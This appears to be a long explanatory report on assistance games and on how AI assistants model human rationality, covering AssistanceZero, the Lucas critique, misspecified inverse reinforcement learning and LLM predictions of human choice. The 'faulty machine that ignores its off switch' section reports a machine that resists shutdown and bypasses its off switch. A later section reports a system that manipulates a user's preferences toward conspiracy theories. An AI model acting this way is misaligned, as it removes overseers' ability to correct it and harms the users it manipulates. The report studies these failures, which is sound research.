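Milli and Dragan also used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours to reach a goal. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from watching them and that they would also earn whatever that person scored. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk over them repeatedly.

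As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the other robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching came from cognitive science, and its settings were the ones that best matched these same people.

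Part of the explanation is that people within each group differed. The literal model was the better fit for about 90% of the literal group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot using the literal model hardly changed. A drop of that size would still have left the robot using the teaching model ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that the simulation did not include.

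Giving the robot a model that predicted people better did not help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. In a version of their example with drinks, a robot has records of nine mornings. On three of them, a tea-lover took tea twice and juice once. On the other six, a coffee-lover took coffee four times and juice twice. The first model correctly assumes that each takes juice a third of the time, so when the robot sees juice, it still gives each person a probability of a half. The second model wrongly assumes that the coffee-lover takes juice two thirds of the time. It predicts the drinks less well, but it leads the robot to give the coffee-lover a probability of two thirds after seeing juice, which is the coffee-lover's actual share of the juice mornings.

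The second model does better only because the robot starts by treating the two people as equally likely, even though the coffee-lover accounts for six of the nine mornings. The error about juice happens to correct the error in the prior. If the robot started with the right prior, the first model would also reach two thirds. So improving one part of a robot's model can make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

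Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach instead of building robots that rely on skilled teaching, and note that simpler robots may be easier to teach. Auction designers reached a similar view when they replaced a rule that people found hard to understand with an easier one.

### A building assistant for real people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem than these examples. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house out of blocks while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Each correct action on a block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

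A standard learning method had to learn to predict the plan and act on it at the same time, and the assistants it produced hardly helped. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. Its neural network predicts the plan and the player's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human to train the assistant, and they made eight. Two tried to score as well as possible, one of them with an approximation of noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human assistant. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table shows how much of a house some of the eight completed alone.

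| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% |
| Approximately noisily rational | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 44% | 75% | 91% |

The two reward-maximising models built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when tested across all eight simulated humans. The imitators were slower than real people, probably because their small errors accumulated. The imitators predicted individual actions slightly better than the combined models did, but the combined models seemed to produce the best assistants.

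The combined model resembles one of Rabin's portable extensions. A setting moves it towards pure reward-seeking or pure imitation, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value that gave a realistic building speed while still predicting actions fairly well. But unlike Laibson's beta, the setting does not represent any particular mistake, so it gives little idea of how people would behave in another task.

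A simulated human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built about 26% of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper saved only about four actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 real people. After a practice round, each person built the same house once alone, once with each assistant and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the human helper's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, for example, it would remove others like them.

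This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful machine without assuming a rational human. The approach also didn't require deciding in advance whether people teach, because any teaching in the recordings became part of the simulated human. But participants knew their goal, theta, exactly because they could see the finished house as a transparent outline, whereas someone planning a real house might change their mind halfway through. A misplaced block was also easy to remove.

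### What the newest algorithms ask of people

Two papers from 2026 offer stronger guarantees than AssistanceZero but require more of the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends robots that expect the person to teach them. In its example, there is already a tower of two blocks. The person places one more block, and then the robot places another. The person wants either both new blocks beside the tower (plan A) or one beside it and one on top (plan B).

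Suppose the person wants plan A, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2. The person puts their block beside the tower. If the robot expects a literal human, it assumes that someone who wanted plan B would do the same half the time, so its belief in plan A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It puts its own block on top and completes plan B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own beside the tower and still completed plan B, so neither move gets the person plan A.

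If a person puts their block beside the tower, a robot that expects teaching infers that they want plan A and builds it, because someone who wanted plan B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. That signal would take the person no extra effort, because plan B can start with either block.

The same example illustrates the disagreement with Milli and Dragan. If 20% of people want plan A and the rest want plan B, the robot that expects a literal human is right 80% of the time, whether or not people teach. The robot that expects teaching is always right with teachers but only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want plan B put their block beside the tower and get plan A. On average, expecting teaching is better only if more than half of people teach. But people who want plan A can always get it from the robot that expects teaching, and never from the other.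 *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives priority to this kind of control, while Milli and Dragan compare average payoffs.

The guarantee holds only if the teacher is perfectly rational and knows the robot's initial beliefs. The teacher also imagines a slightly noisy robot that expects a literal human. Such a robot would normally build plan B whatever the teacher did, so the teacher's only reason to signal is that the robot might make a mistake. If the imagined robot's noise level, tau, is 1, the right signal is worth about 0.9 more than the wrong one to a teacher who wants plan A. If tau is 0.1, the difference is only about 0.0025. A perfectly rational teacher would still act on that difference, but a teacher whose own tau was 0.1 would choose the right signal barely more than half the time. The paper's tests used simulated people.

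Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach their 63% guarantee by having the human change plans rarely while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever the human is doing. The assistant can use any of several standard learning methods, but the human needs a much more demanding algorithm to plan for both of them.

The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the robot in Chan and colleagues' bandit game never did. A household robot would need a reliable way to find out how satisfied its owner was. This could be as hard as knowing the human's algorithm, since Joe might rate his cake highly at lunch and regret eating it later that day.

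Learning is also slow. Ignoring minor factors, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code in which sequences of the human's actions stand for instructions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many rounds. People who can talk to their machines already have something like this code, but they would still have to work out which instructions to give.

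## When the machine acts on a wrong model of people

Economists used the rational-agent model for well over a century while knowing it was false. One safeguard was that people read its conclusions and could ignore any they doubted. In an assistance game, a model of the person is part of the machine, which acts on whatever the model implies. This is the main reason to doubt that the economists' experience applies to assistance games.

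### One model with two uses

AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Alex Flint argued about this in an online discussion of the Berkeley research that produced assistance games. Flint worried that the research depended too much on treating people as agents who pursue goals. Shah replied that "all models are wrong; some are useful", and that any system people build will rest on a misspecified model, meaning one whose assumptions exclude the truth. He concluded that critics who expect such a system to misbehave should explain exactly how.

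Flint called this a fair request, but pointed out that researchers use the agent model both to understand the machines they build and, by building it into those machines, to give them a way of understanding people. Researchers can revise their own understanding whenever they need to, but the machine can revise its model only if someone has worked out how to make that part of its algorithms adjustable.

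Shah's demand resembles Rodrik's test, which is to ask what conclusion would change if an assumption were more realistic. Shah agreed that the criticism would be correct about a machine that literally followed the best pair of policies from CIRL, especially because CIRL assumes a fixed reward function and people change. But Shah saw no reason why the criticism should apply to intelligent systems in general.

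### The Lucas critique

Governments also act on models of people, so economists have faced a version of Flint's problem. By the 1970s, many believed that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, because their statistical models contained such a trade-off. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that models like these could forecast well and still be useless for judging a new policy, because people's decisions depend on their expectations, which a new policy changes.

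Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

u = 6 − 0.5 · (p − pe)

Here u is unemployment, p is inflation and pe is expected inflation, all in per cent. For years, inflation varies between 0% and 4%, and people expect 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations finds that the line u = 7 − 0.5p fits perfectly. The government wants unemployment of 4%, so it raises inflation to 6%. This works in the first year. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment goes back to 6%, with inflation three times as high as it used to be. If the government now returned to 2% inflation while people still expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 8%.

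Lucas objected that the relationship changes when the policy does. More data from the earlier years would not have helped, because the line described those years correctly.

Lucas also explained that the forecasters were so successful because they kept adjusting their equations to allow for recent errors. In the example, an economist who did this would change the 7 to a 9 after the second year, and the forecasts would be accurate again as long as inflation stayed at 6%. But the new line implies that 10% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. If the government tried that, the next adjusted line would imply that 14% inflation was needed.

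Keynesian economists doubted that this effect explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and they tried to measure how much it mattered in practice.

Lucas was writing only about economic policy, but something similar could happen in a home. Suppose a heating system is designed to treat its owner's settings as only partly reliable, so it heats the house to the midpoint between the setting and 20 degrees. An owner who wants 22 degrees learns to set it to 24. The manufacturer sees in its records that this owner always chooses 24, and releases software that keeps the house at 24 without asking. The records were accurate, but they showed how the owner behaved under the old software.

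Lucas's remedy, as *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) describes it, was to build models on "deep parameters" such as tastes and technology, which should stay the same when policy changes. Theta is meant to be such a parameter. Assistance games are better protected from Lucas's critique than the old economic models because they represent how the person responds to the machine. A heating system that modeled its customer as compensating for the midpoint rule would have inferred 22 degrees. This protection fails if the person responds differently than the model assumes, or if the machine changes what the person wants.

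### How errors in the model affect the inferred goal

Research on inverse reinforcement learning gives some answers to Shah's question. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They had a program infer how much she cared about the task, assuming she was noisily rational with an unknown tau. After she had put the task off for six days, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second program, which allowed for present bias, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

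A robot using the first program might have thrown out Alice's notes on the sixth day. Wrong assumptions about what people know can be just as misleading. If someone walks to a closed café, a machine that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions about people are harmless when a machine has unlimited data. They note that inverse reinforcement learning roughly corresponds to revealed preference. They proved that if the machine assumes perfect rationality, no error in that assumption is harmless. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer, because even with the wrong noise formula the machine will still find the best course of action if the person is always more likely to take the best action than any other.

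This guarantee does not extend to the second-best action. Suppose someone likes coffee best, then tea, then juice, but chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 20% and juice 30%, because the juice is at the front of the fridge. The robot correctly infers that coffee is their favourite, but also that they prefer juice to tea, so it will bring juice instead of tea when the coffee runs out. Skalse and Abate proved that to rank every course of action correctly, the machine needs the right formula and can be wrong only about tau.

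None of the standard models can guarantee that a machine will choose the best action if it is wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sandwich now, worth 1, and a hot meal in two hours. If they discount by 30% an hour, the meal must be worth 1/0.7², or about 2.04. A robot that uses a rate of 10% an hour will calculate that it is worth 1/0.9², or about 1.23. If the robot could make the hot meal immediately for an extra cost of 0.5, it would serve the sandwich instead, although the person would be better off with the meal.

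These theorems require exact agreement, so an error that counts as harmful under them may be tiny. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would usually give a nearly correct answer, but left this for later work.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a model of a person can be almost perfect and still lead to a completely wrong reward function. Suppose people can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a robot infers each person's ideal setting from the one they choose. Suppose also that people whose ideal is almost exactly 0 are far more likely than anyone else to choose exactly 0.62. This quirk affects such a narrow range of the dial that it hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the robot's model leaves it out, and the robot sees one of them choose 0.62, it will infer an ideal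 much higher than 0.

The proof places the quirk exactly where the robot happened to look, so meeting such a person would take remarkably bad luck. Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. Under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred theta is at most

(2/c) · D,

where D measures the average difference between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour, and c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish between values of theta. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error. In the drinks example, suppose coffee is worth 1 more than tea, and the person chooses it 70% of the time instead of the 73% that the formula predicts. With a tau of 1, the robot will infer an advantage of 0.85, which is wrong but close.

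The main condition is roughly that if someone already prefers an option, making it more valuable never turns them against it. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation task. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit when the condition does not hold could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

Their experiments mostly used simulated people, who were shortsighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. They also recorded 10 real people landing a spacecraft in a game, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot then had to infer from the imitator's behaviour where the landing pad was. The closer the robot's model was to the imitator, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

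That is good evidence that small errors can be harmless when the biases are those of real people. But the team improved the robot's model by mixing in more and more of the imitator, so every step was certain to bring it closer to the truth. A researcher who adds present bias to the model of someone who is actually forgetful can't be sure of that. The theorem also limits the error but doesn't ensure that it falls at every step. In Milli and Dragan's juice example, a more accurate model of behaviour led to a worse inference.

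Errors can also grow when each player acts on their own model of the game. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) proved that in some networks of players, tiny differences between these models can leave everyone far worse off than they expected. Networks in which players' actions strongly reinforce one another are especially vulnerable. For example, suppose each of two players does best by choosing 1 plus 99% of the other's choice. They should both choose 100. If one of them believes that the 1 is really 0.99, that player will choose 99, so a disagreement of 0.01 changes the choice by 1. Ferguson and colleagues studied players with separate interests. When players share a payoff, small errors in their actions do less harm, but a small error in their beliefs could still lead to a large error in their actions.

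### A faulty machine that ignores its off switch

The worst errors are those that people cannot correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a game in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if theta is 0 and −50 if theta is 1. The two values of theta are equally likely. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which makes it score the −50 as +54.

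A faulty machine scores the risky action as 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever theta is. It treats the person's orders, including an order to shut down, only as evidence about theta, so no order can change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average value of a game by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, people would do better not to use these machines.

If engineers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can tell it to play safe and switch it off if it does not. This yields 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will bypass the point where the person can switch it off if it finds a way. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down does not help, because working machines will then shut down too. Engineers could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the machine expected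 from carrying on, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding shutdown, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, would be enough to make the machine avoid it.

Ryan Carey, who wrote the paper, chose the payoffs and the rate of faults, so these games do not show how often such failures would occur. The error is also in the machine's reward function, not in its assumptions about human rationality. However, Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure, and the robot that took an order for decaf to be a slip is a milder case. These examples give Shah a specific answer, which is that a wrong model can make a machine treat every correction as irrelevant, whereas an economist's colleagues can refuse to act on a result that contains a sign error.

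### Preferences that the machine can change

Lucas's remedy works only if tastes stay the same when policy changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that can change the preferences they serve. In its main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this at −100 today, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each interaction. The first conspiracy theory lowers the sum by 100 and each later one raises it by 100, so the system will convert him if it expects more than two interactions.

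Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective. A system could instead learn Bob's preferences at the start and serve those for ever. The basic assistance game does much the same, because it assumes that theta never changes. This protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing them to him, even though he would return to his old views if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

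They compared eight ways to define what such a machine should aim for. Each either encouraged influence that people might object to or was so cautious that in many situations the machine could only do nothing. The mathematics alone cannot settle which influence is acceptable, because the numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a child who hates reading and comes to love it.

A person's current ambitions are not always a reliable guide either. In a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but they would dislike being one. If an assistant motivated them to try, they would later wish it had not.

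Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. But this problem is harder than the one Lucas described. An economist can often assume that a change in monetary policy won't affect people's tastes. A designer has much less reason to assume this about a machine that talks to someone every day.

### What language models assume about people

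Large language models aren't given a formula for human choice, so they offer a partial test of Shah's view that intelligent systems in general need not treat people as too rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that paid more on average, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

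Someone who dislikes risk can rationally turn down the gamble with the higher average payout, so part of this gap may reflect tastes rather than mistakes. Even so, GPT-4o predicted people's choices poorly, with a correlation of only 0.61 between its predictions and what they chose.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from their choices, which is closer to what a machine does in an assistance game. The models compared 47 choices someone had made between groups of sweets, and judged how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. People also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, so someone who checked the machine's reasoning might well find it sensible and miss the error. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to economists' reliance on *homo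 economicus*.

The models in that study date from 2024, and later studies have mostly examined how models make choices themselves or stand in for human participants. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that stood in for people in business experiments made decisions that were, on average, closer to optimal than people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational than those that do not. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

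Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when hints suggested that the purchase was an indulgence as when they suggested that it was practical. Such hints sway people in the same direction. Under the theory the team tested, people respond this way because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and hint that the team could analyse showed both changes. A model that matches people's choices for different reasons may stop matching them when circumstances change.

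None of these later studies shows whether the newest models still expect people to be more rational than they are. But in Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted a person's choices between lotteries better after it had seen 13 of that person's earlier choices, which suggests that a model can correct some of its errors by using information about the individual.

### Keeping several models of people

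A possible reply to Flint is that a machine could hold several models of people and adjust its confidence in each as it learns. The program that allowed for present bias did this with Alice, and so did De Peuter and Kaski's assistant when it worked out which tourists had an anchoring bias.

The method is much less reliable if all of the models are wrong. Suppose a robot considers two explanations of a person's lunches and cannot see how the cafeteria arranges its counter. One is that the person prefers cake but takes whatever comes first, which the robot believes is fruit on 60% of days. The other is that the person strongly prefers fruit and takes it on 85% of days. In fact, the person slightly prefers fruit and takes it on 70% of days. If the robot starts at even odds, after 100 typical lunches it will be 99.4% confident that the person prefers cake, and after 200 the odds will be about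 24,000 to 1.

The robot could discover the problem by testing its preferred explanation against the data as well as against the other explanation. Its preferred explanation predicts about 120 fruit lunches out of 200, but there were 140, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Milli and colleagues' check on a robot's first ten orders is broadly similar. A designer could have the robot go back to asking whenever its explanation fails such a test.

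But some errors would pass the test. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks will predict 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better, but it would score lower if it made a few small mistakes about how they pursue it. Less realistic models have scored better in other fields too. For a long time, simple programs that predicted each word from the few before it did better than programs based on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a grammatical structure.

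A machine could predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a long-term smoker would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts this behaviour, but he may be addicted and not value smoking at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine cannot settle such questions from behaviour alone, however many models it considers.

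Revision also takes time, and the machine goes on acting in the meantime. The forecasters Lucas described constantly revised their equations, which kept their forecasts accurate but did not make the equations a sound basis for choosing the next policy. A machine that constantly updates its model of a person could have the same weakness whenever it tries a new way of helping.

Developers can replace a machine's models too, for example by updating its software. This restores the economists' safeguard only if the machine allows it. Carey argues that people could rely on a machine to accept correction only if it was uncertain about everything that might matter, and that reasoning about so many possibilities would take an impractical amount of computation. Designers will therefore have to leave some possibilities out, and the machine cannot learn that an omitted possibility is true. To correct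 the resulting errors, people need to be able to stop the machine even when its model of them is wrong.

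## Repairing the rational-agent model or replacing it

Designers can choose which model of people a machine starts with, though no model will be perfect. Most of the researchers described so far started with a rational person and corrected the model one error at a time. Critics in both economics and AI think this was the wrong starting point. The critics in AI trace their field's assumptions to economics, but the comparison below of how repairs have turned out in the two fields is this report's inference.

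### The case for repair

Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics, compared people's departures from rationality to optical illusions, such as when one of two equal lines looks longer. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) quotes his conclusion that "illusions demonstrate the need for rulers".

Allais's problem illustrates this, because the answers are puzzling only if one expects people to obey the independence axiom. The off-switch theorem has been useful in the same way, because it gave a definite result for a rational person. Later researchers could then add an error rate and calculate how many mistakes it takes to undo that result.

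Rabin's portable extensions add a further safeguard because each contains the rational-agent model as a special case. Even Berg and Gigerenzer, who reject this approach overall, concede that it allows clean tests of the model.

### The case for replacement

Nathan Berg, an economist, and Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, describe the history of theories about risk as a "repair program". Bernoulli replaced winnings with utilities to account for the coin-tossing game, and Kahneman and Tversky also replaced the probabilities to account for choices like Allais's. In each version, people were still supposed to multiply every outcome by a weight, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. There was little evidence that people do this, and each repair made the calculation harder. Similarly, Laibson's present-biased consumers search through every possible spending plan, as rational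 ones do, and then apply an extra parameter.

Berg and Gigerenzer also object to how economists test these models, because extra parameters always improve the fit to data already collected. In one set of 100 pairs of gambles, prospect theory matched the majority's choice 99% of the time when researchers picked the parameters to suit those gambles. With the parameters Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, it predicted only 75% of majority choices. A rule called the priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted 85%.

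For gambles with only gains, the rule begins with the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the biggest prize, the person takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. Otherwise they compare the chances of getting the worst outcome, and if these differ by at least 10 percentage points, they take the gamble where it is less likely. If that does not settle the matter either, they go for the biggest prize. Applied to Allais's problem, the rule gives both of the usual answers:

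| Step | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | $1 million against nothing, a gap of more than $500,000: take A | Nothing in both: continue |
| Chance of the worst outcome | Not needed | 89% against 90%, too close: continue |
| Biggest prize | Not needed | $1 million against $5 million: take B |

Allais's problem was already famous when psychologists proposed the rule, so this counts as an explanation and not as a new prediction.

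Rules like this also avoid trade-offs that people may be unwilling or unable to make. Suppose someone is choosing among 20 houses with five features each. Comparing every pair on every feature takes 5 × 20 × 19 / 2 = 950 comparisons, whereas ruling out houses below a certain size takes 20 checks. Standard utility functions do not allow a strict minimum, because enough bathrooms can always make up for a lack of space. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that, by the same logic, enough ice cream could make up for losing nearly all of your time with your grandmother. A robot that assumed such trade-offs might keep suggesting small houses to someone who had ruled them out.

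Gigerenzer's alternative standard, ecological rationality, is how well a rule works in the surroundings where people use it. Berg and Gigerenzer defend it with Thaler's own analogy to optical illusions. Some drawings fool us because our eyes correct for depth, but without that correction railway tracks would seem to narrow into the distance and look unfit for trains. Berg and Gigerenzer also knew of no study showing that people who break the axioms earn less, die younger or are less happy.

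By this standard, someone who takes the tea at the front of the cupboard may be acting sensibly, because it saves them a search. But judging how well a rule works requires a measure of success, such as money or accuracy. The machine in an assistance game does not have one, because it does not know theta.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, doubts that simple rules are more realistic. Moscati argues that even the priority heuristic is too demanding for people to be carrying it out, consciously or unconsciously, but doesn't consider this a flaw, because a model can account for choices without describing what happens in the mind. That may be enough for an economist, but a helper also has to distinguish people's mistakes from their preferences.

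### Learning the model from data

A third approach is to have a computer search for the model. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They then trained neural networks under different restrictions. One network had to multiply utilities by probabilities, as expected utility theory does, but could learn any utility function. Another could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory. In the least restricted network, the appeal of one gamble could depend on what the other offered. The table shows how often each network predicted the majority's choice in new problems.

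| Model | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |
| Least restricted network | 84.8% |

On this measure, the field's most famous repair added less than one percentage point. Letting each gamble's appeal depend on the other gambles on offer helped more. This is a difficulty for assistance games, because a reward function normally assigns each outcome a value independent of the alternatives.

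However, the search supported much of the economists' work. The utility function that the first network learned looked much like those economists had proposed. Depending on the gambles, the mixture in the table switches between two utility functions, one of them loss-averse, and between accurate and distorted probabilities. It predicted nearly as well as the least restricted network and is much easier to understand. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory. And when Peterson and colleagues used only as much data as earlier experiments had produced, theories designed by people tended to predict better than the networks. A household robot sees relatively few choices by any one person, so it should probably start from the older theories.

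More data can also bring new errors. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on laboratory experiments and tested it on Peterson and colleagues' data, which came from people working online. In new laboratory problems, the network's estimate of how many people would choose each gamble was typically off by about 7 percentage points. With the online data, the error rose to about 17 points. The online participants split more evenly between the gambles, even when one was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues then added an older theory of human error, assuming that some online participants were guessing and that the others chose with extra noise, which cut the network's error to about 12 points.

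The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 57% for specialised models from psychology and economics, and it did better in all but one experiment. The comparison slightly favoured Centaur, because it could adapt to a person's earlier choices, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody.

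Centaur also predicted people's choices well in new tasks. Its training data included people choosing between two slot machines, and between more than three, but never between exactly three. With three, it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the rule's two parts then fitted people's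 choices as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine simple rules, though a weighted average of rules is close to the weighing and adding that Gigerenzer rejects.

Critics deny that Centaur explains human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues for dropping the claims about cognition and putting Centaur to practical use, for example in medicine or disaster response. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture of behaviour, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) similarly argues that how people and machines work through a task distinguishes them better than their answers do.

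The more serious objection for an assistance game, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved, is that even a perfect prediction of what Joe will take from the cafeteria counter does not reveal what he would like. Data-driven models can still be useful for training a helper, as AssistanceZero showed with its simulated builders, but the designer has to supply the goal or an assumption that allows it to be inferred.

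Many researchers now combine theory and data. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the first paper on assistance games, co-wrote *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* with Plonsky, Apel and colleagues. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used existing theory to choose which kinds of model to compare and neural networks to fill in the details. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. The network predicted people's first moves better than the leading theories did.

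### The same division in AI alignment

Some defenders of assistance games treat them as a guide to what people should want from a machine, and leave open how to build it. They argue that a machine with a long future would take great care to learn people's goals. If that future were a billion years long, a thousand years would be a millionth of it. Spending that long to learn one fact about what people want would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed. But these defenders accept that the machine also needs the right model of how people's behaviour reveals their goals.

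There is also no clear way to build such a machine with current methods. Developers train a large network until it behaves well on their examples. Many different programs could produce the same behaviour. Only some would represent uncertainty about people's goals, and developers have no direct way to choose one of those.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want richer models of people. They think noisy rationality leaves out too much, and that a list of known biases will always omit undiscovered ones. They prefer resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This one principle can suggest which errors to look for. They also hope it could get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though it would do so by adding a normative assumption of its own.

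Resource rationality implies that a machine should learn more from careful decisions than from hurried ones. Suppose someone grabs tea on the way out of the door on Monday, then chooses coffee on Saturday after thinking for a while. If a robot starts at even odds and uses the same tau for both days, the choices cancel out and it learns nothing. If it uses a tau of 2 for the hurried choice and 0.5 for the careful one, it will be about 82% confident that the person prefers coffee.

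So far this is another repair, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to replace preferences as what a machine should learn. In their account, people judge their options by several values, try to weigh them against each other, and then decide. Sometimes the weighing fails, as it did for the person choosing between a flat near work and one near family. A machine that learned only the final choice would not learn the reasons for it, and might badly misjudge what the person would want in a new situation.

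They therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for being a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. They would still let machines learn reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality. The drink-making robot's task would probably count as one of these.

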